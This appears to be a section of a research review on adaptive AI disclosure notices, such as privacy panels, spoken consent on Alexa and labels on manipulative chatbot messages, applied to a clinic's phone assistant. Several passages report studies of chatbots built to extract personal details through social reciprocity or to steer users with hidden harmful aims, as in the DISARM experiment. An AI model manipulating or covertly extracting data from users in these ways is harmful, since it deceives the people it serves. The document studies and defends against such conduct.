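The system itself makes requests, changes roles and takes actions, so a developer can attach a notice to each of these steps. Sensitive topics and confusion are harder to handle because software has to infer them from the caller's words and will sometimes be wrong. A clinic with a small budget should start with notices for the system's own steps.

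Even a request for data can be hard to recognise if the chatbot doesn't ask directly. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal details. The most effective ones used social give and take, and people noticed little risk to their privacy. A trigger that recognised only direct questions such as "What is your date of birth?" would miss such indirect requests.

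A disclosure should give users the information relevant to whatever triggered it. For example, a chatbot that is about to argue for a policy should state its purpose, as in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. The form of the disclosure should depend on the stakes. A short sentence is enough for a change of role, but the system should wait for the user's answer before it cancels an appointment.

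The record lists what the person has heard and when. Without it, a caller with six symptoms might hear six times that a nurse will read the answers. But if the record is linked to a phone number, the system could skip a notice that someone needs, for example when a patient's father calls from the same phone. So the system should start a new record when it can't tell who is calling. It also needs a fallback for people whose confusion it misses. Answering truthfully when asked, as Gausen and colleagues recommend, works without a detector.

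### Privacy chatbots and spoken consent

Researchers proposed conversational notices before modern chatbots existed. *PriBots*, a 2016 workshop paper by Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues, suggested replacing long privacy policies with a chatbot that people could question. A user might ask who could see their birthday on Facebook and tell the bot to restrict access, without searching through several pages of settings.

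The bot would turn the question into a structured query, search the policy for an answer and estimate how likely that answer was to be right. If its confidence was high enough, it would reply in ordinary language. Otherwise it would apologise and link to the full policy. A high confidence threshold would leave many questions unanswered, while a low one would produce more wrong answers. Harkous and colleagues also wanted the bot to vary its sentences to reduce habituation. Their paper proposed the design but didn't test it with users.

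Large language models have since made such a system practical. *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2024) tested one with 100 participants. It guided people through a website's policy without requiring them to think of questions. People who used it understood the policy better and finished faster than people without it. They scored an average of 2.6 out of 3 for comprehension and took 5.5 minutes.

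*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared a text assistant with a speaking character in virtual reality. Speech seemed suitable for a first summary, while text was better for details that people wanted to review. The assistant made people think more about privacy, but price, appearance and usefulness still mattered more to their choices. A clinic could likewise give a short notice during a call and send the details by text message.

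Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, provides an early commercial example of a spoken notice with a trigger. In 2021, Amazon began letting outside programs, called skills, request personal data during a conversation. In Amazon's sample dialogue, the user asks for a ride, the skill explains that it needs a name, location and mobile number, and Alexa asks for permission. The user can reply "I approve" or "no".

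Alexa's spoken consent request comes when the data is needed, the timing Schaub favoured for phone apps. But Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, found serious problems with the request. Alexa normally prompts the user again after eight seconds, which pressures people to answer quickly. The sample dialogue took about 20 seconds and still didn't identify the skill's developer. A user who had already given a destination might agree just to avoid starting again. Users could give consent by voice but couldn't withdraw it that way. Alexa and the skill also spoke in the same voice, so a dishonest skill could imitate the official request.

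In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, Seymour, Coté and Such (2023) asked eight experts from universities, industry and public policy to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. Seven scored highly for relevance, feasibility and ease of use. They included a clear spoken "yes", an explanation of how to withdraw consent, a voice command for doing so, and a way to distinguish the request from the skill's speech, such as a different voice. Several experts thought a dialogue containing everything the law requires would be too long to use, so it would need a written policy to support it.

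Reading the AI notice on the clinic's line in a second voice could make it stand out, but callers might think they had reached two different assistants, a risk raised in the 2022 paper. Nobody in the expert study heard the alternatives, so a clinic would have to test them with patients.

Clinicians have since begun asking patients for spoken consent to use AI "scribes", which listen to the conversation and write the notes. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* evaluated a pilot in New York with 18 clinicians, who asked for consent at the start of each visit, and 103 patients. But patients can't always predict what they will want to discuss. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports that patients may ask the doctor to switch the scribe off partway through, or hesitate before discussing their mental or sexual health.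 It suggests treating consent as a continuing negotiation, with a visible pause button and a sign that recording is under way. An adaptive system could offer to pause when a sensitive subject comes up.

### A warning just before a message is sent

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) ran the closest test of a just-in-time notice in a chatbot, reported in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and asked ten computer science students to do everyday tasks with it, such as drafting emails and searching contracts. The documents the students worked with contained personal details, and the students weren't told that the study was about privacy.

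In the first session, eight students showed no sign of considering privacy and shared most of the sensitive information. In the second, a panel appeared beside the chat whenever a student tried to send a name, address, phone number or similar detail. The student could remove the detail, replace it with a fake or less precise one, or send the message unchanged. Of the nine who tried to send sensitive details, three disguised everything the panel flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all. After seeing the panel, four students began removing some details before pressing send.

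Everyone used the version without the panel first, so practice may explain some of the change. But the students had already said in a survey that protecting such information mattered, and most did little to protect it until the panel appeared. Their earlier inaction was therefore more likely due to forgetfulness than ignorance.

The panel had a worrying side effect. It was designed not to flag some sensitive information, such as bank account numbers, and only one student looked for details it might have missed. Four others noticed or suspected such details but did nothing to protect them. People who are used to being warned about risks may assume there is no risk when no warning appears. If a clinic's system usually announces its limits, users could develop the same false confidence when the system fails to recognise one.

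Repetition was a problem even in a single session. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), most students found the interruption helpful, but two found it tedious, especially when it flagged names they didn't consider sensitive. Some students reopened the privacy settings each time the panel appeared to confirm that nothing had changed. The researchers recommend hiding parts of the panel that stay the same. Two students wanted the panel to remember how they had disguised earlier details, which would be another use for a record.

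### What users ask for

*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* reports interviews with 21 people, held between August and October 2025. Twenty of them also sketched the notices they wanted. One participant wanted a warning every time the app opened, like the label on a cigarette packet or the safety screen in a car. Others preferred a single notice at sign-up, or a badge that always showed whether the company was using their conversations for training.

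Eight of the 20 people wanted something interactive, such as a chatbot for privacy questions or a card that opened to show more detail. Eight also wanted a short explanation when they changed a privacy setting, and some wanted a chance to reconsider before the change took effect. People generally wanted a brief summary before choosing a product and more detailed information and controls while using it. Seven wanted finer control over permissions, and some of them wanted to set a time limit, such as "this session only".

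These requests make sense because people use the same chatbot for tasks with very different risks. About half of the interviewees felt uneasy about using AI for sensitive matters such as legal problems or confidential work. A setting that suits a request for a recipe may not suit a question about a lawsuit an hour later. One participant complained that she didn't see announcements of new terms when she returned to an old chat. A system that responded to changes could show the announcement in that chat.

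Interactive questions and answers were popular in the sketches, but only two of the ten students opened the list of questions in the privacy panel, and only one read any of it. Students used the panel's warning and the buttons for disguising details much more, probably because these were in plain view and helped with the task.

### Labels on manipulative messages

DISARM is a prototype chat interface that uses adaptive disclosure to address manipulation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, first tried an early version on 12 volunteers aged 22 to 35. The volunteers asked a chatbot with a hidden aim for advice, then reviewed the conversation with a researcher.

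The early version put a small tag under each manipulative message, naming the type of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the message highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic. A panel beside the chat listed every tactic used so far. The volunteers read the tags, which took no effort, and opened some of the explanations. One said they had felt pushed without knowing how, and that the tags made this clearer. The volunteers rarely used the panel because it had too much information and distracted from the conversation.

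The researchers replaced the panel with a summary that users could open when they wanted. They kept one blocking notice so that everyone would be warned at least once that the chatbot could be manipulative. This notice had appeared before some volunteers finished reading the message it referred to, so the final version waits until users have had time to read. After that, DISARM doesn't interrupt. Most volunteers wanted to be able to continue without repeated warnings.

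The main experiment had 488 American participants. Each chose a topic they were unsure about and exchanged seven to ten messages with an agent that had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half saw DISARM's notice after the agent's third reply, and then its tags.

| Average result | Without DISARM (250 people) | With DISARM (238 people) |
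|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief towards the agent's aim, on a 100-point scale | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in confidence about that belief | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Belief that the agent had good intentions (higher means stronger) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Belief that the advice was biased (higher means stronger) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

DISARM reduced the shift by 78%. The difference is plausibly about 8 to 16 points, which is substantial even at the low end. DISARM changed people's opinion of the agent more than their intention to follow its advice, so people who recognise bad advice may still act on some of it.

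Most people who knew about the manipulation still didn't confront it. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from people who had DISARM. In about 40%, the person carried on with the conversation. In 28% they disputed what the agent had said, but in fewer than 5% they challenged its motives. A notice could make resistance easier by including a button that lets people ask the agent for the other side of the argument.

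The experiment can't show how much the tags contributed. Everyone with DISARM also saw the blocking notice, and telling people that a chatbot may be manipulating them could account for most of the effect. Purpose disclosure alone halved persuasion in the UK political experiment. A third group with the notice but no tags would show whether the adaptive tags are worth building. The notice was only partly adaptive. Its wording depended on the conversation, but it always appeared after the third reply.

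A more serious limitation is that DISARM didn't have to detect tactics from the conversation, because the agent wrote down its tactic before each reply and DISARM read this plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels barely matched theirs. Every agent in the experiment was also manipulative, so the results don't show how people would react if DISARM wrongly flagged an honest one.

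### How false alarms bring fatigue back

A system that looks for confused users will make similar mistakes, and the harm they do depends on how many users are confused. In an invented example, 1,000 people use a clinic's chat service. A detector sends a reminder to 90% of those who mistake the AI for a person, but also wrongly sends one to 10% of everyone else.

| | 2% of users are mistaken | 30% of users are mistaken |
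|---|---|---|
| Mistaken users | 20 | 300 |
| Mistaken users who get a reminder | 18 | 270 |
| Other users who get a reminder | 98 | 70 |
| All reminders | 116 | 340 |
| Share of reminders that reach people who weren't mistaken | 84% | 21% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but when few users are mistaken, even a small error rate among everyone else produces more reminders than the mistaken users do. Both situations are realistic. Only 1% to 2% of people in the UK political experiment didn't know they were talking to an AI, compared with about a third of the women who texted with HeartBot.

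At 2%, reminding everybody would send 980 unnecessary reminders instead of 98. Even with the detector, someone who knows that the service is an AI and uses it every weekday would get an unnecessary reminder about once every two weeks. If the detector checked each message separately and made independent errors at the same rate, a ten-message conversation would have a 65% chance of at least one unnecessary reminder.

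People who keep getting pointless reminders may learn to dismiss them, which is the fatigue that adaptive disclosure was supposed to prevent. If half of users dismissed reminders unread, only nine of the 20 mistaken people would read one, although the detector had correctly identified 18.

Making the detector stricter helps only up to a point. For at least half the reminders in the first column to reach mistaken users, the detector could fire for no more than about 1.8% of users who are not mistaken. A stricter detector would probably also miss more of the people who need a reminder. It would be easier to use the record to stop sending a reminder once the user has replied "I know", unless something changes. When the evidence is weak, the system could also use a milder form, such as mentioning in its next answer that it is an AI, and interrupt only when there are clear signs of confusion.

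If 30% of users are mistaken, most of the reminders are useful, but a clear notice to everyone at the start would be simpler and could reach all 300 mistaken people. The detector would then be most useful for those who missed the notice. But a notice that worked well might leave only 2% of users mistaken, and most of the reminders would again go to people who didn't need them. A clinic should therefore measure how many callers are still mistaken after the greeting before it pays for a detector. It might accept many false alarms on triage calls, where a mistake about who is listening could affect somebody's health, but not on calls about opening hours.

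### Monitoring users to time a notice

To detect confusion, software has to analyse what people say for signs of what they believe. This could be so intrusive that it is worse than the confusion itself, particularly if the software also looks for distress or loneliness. A list of callers who easily mistake a machine for a person would be valuable to a fraudster.

The AI already has to process a caller's words to answer them, but a judgement that the caller is confused is new information about that person, which a company could store or sell. Defenders' stronger argument is that the detector doesn't always have to send data elsewhere. The privacy panel's detector ran in the user's browser and checked the message before it reached the chatbot.

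That detector only had to recognise the kinds of personal details in the study's documents. Detecting confusion takes more interpretation, which may require a larger model on a company's servers. The assistant in *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* relied on a remote model and an outside voice service, so people had to share data with other companies to learn about privacy. A clinic can avoid much of this sharing by using steps in its own system to trigger disclosures. If it also looks for confusion, it could delete its judgement about the caller at the end of the call and record only that the caller heard the notice.

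### A company that profits from silence

A companion app earns more when people keep talking, and a well-timed notice might make them stop. Its operator could set the detector's threshold so high that the notice almost never appeared, or show it just after an affectionate message. Seymour and colleagues saw a similar conflict of interest in spoken consent, because Amazon and the developers of Alexa skills both benefit when users agree.

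One approach is to let users decide when to see a chatbot's goals. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat with a companion called Day for a month and then revealed its goal for each conversation. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. The researchers recommend making these goals available on demand. This respects people who prefer the illusion, but like any disclosure on request, it doesn't reach users who have no suspicion that would lead them to ask.

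A third party could also handle disclosure. Harkous and colleagues suggested that an outside company could run a privacy bot covering many services. A browser or phone could add AI notices in the same way. A third party has less reason than the operator to withhold a disclosure, but it also has less information. DISARM worked because it could read the agent's plan, which normally only the operator would have, and the attempt to do without the plan failed.

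Regulators could reduce the conflict by deciding which events require a notice and letting the operator choose only the details. The operator would still give an opening notice, whatever its detector found. Required events for AI companions could include asking the user for money or trying to persuade them not to leave.

### Checking a notice that changes

Adaptive notices are harder to check than a fixed label, which an inspector can verify by opening the app. An adaptive notice may appear for one user and not another, and a company could claim that any missing notice wasn't needed. If a language model writes each notice afresh, the wording may also be wrong. Harkous and colleagues asked in 2016 whether a bot's mistaken answer about a privacy policy would be legally binding, and the same question arises if a clinic's AI wrongly promises that a nurse will read every answer. The clinic could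 avoid this by having the system choose from sentences that staff have approved, with a few variations to slow habituation.

Auditors could test when the notice appears by running scripted conversations, much as Gausen and colleagues tested models' answers about identity. For the clinic, they might prepare 100 calls in which the caller plainly thinks the receptionist is a person and 100 in which the caller knows it is an AI. They would count missed notices in the first set and unnecessary ones in the second. The company could publish both error rates, along with how often the notice appears in real calls, so that outsiders could detect an unannounced change to the threshold.

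Scripts can't cover every way a user might be confused, and auditors may disagree about real conversations, as the DISARM researchers did about manipulative replies. Notices attached to the system's own steps are much easier to check. If the clinic has promised to explain why it needs a date of birth, an auditor can check its call logs to see whether the explanation came before the question.
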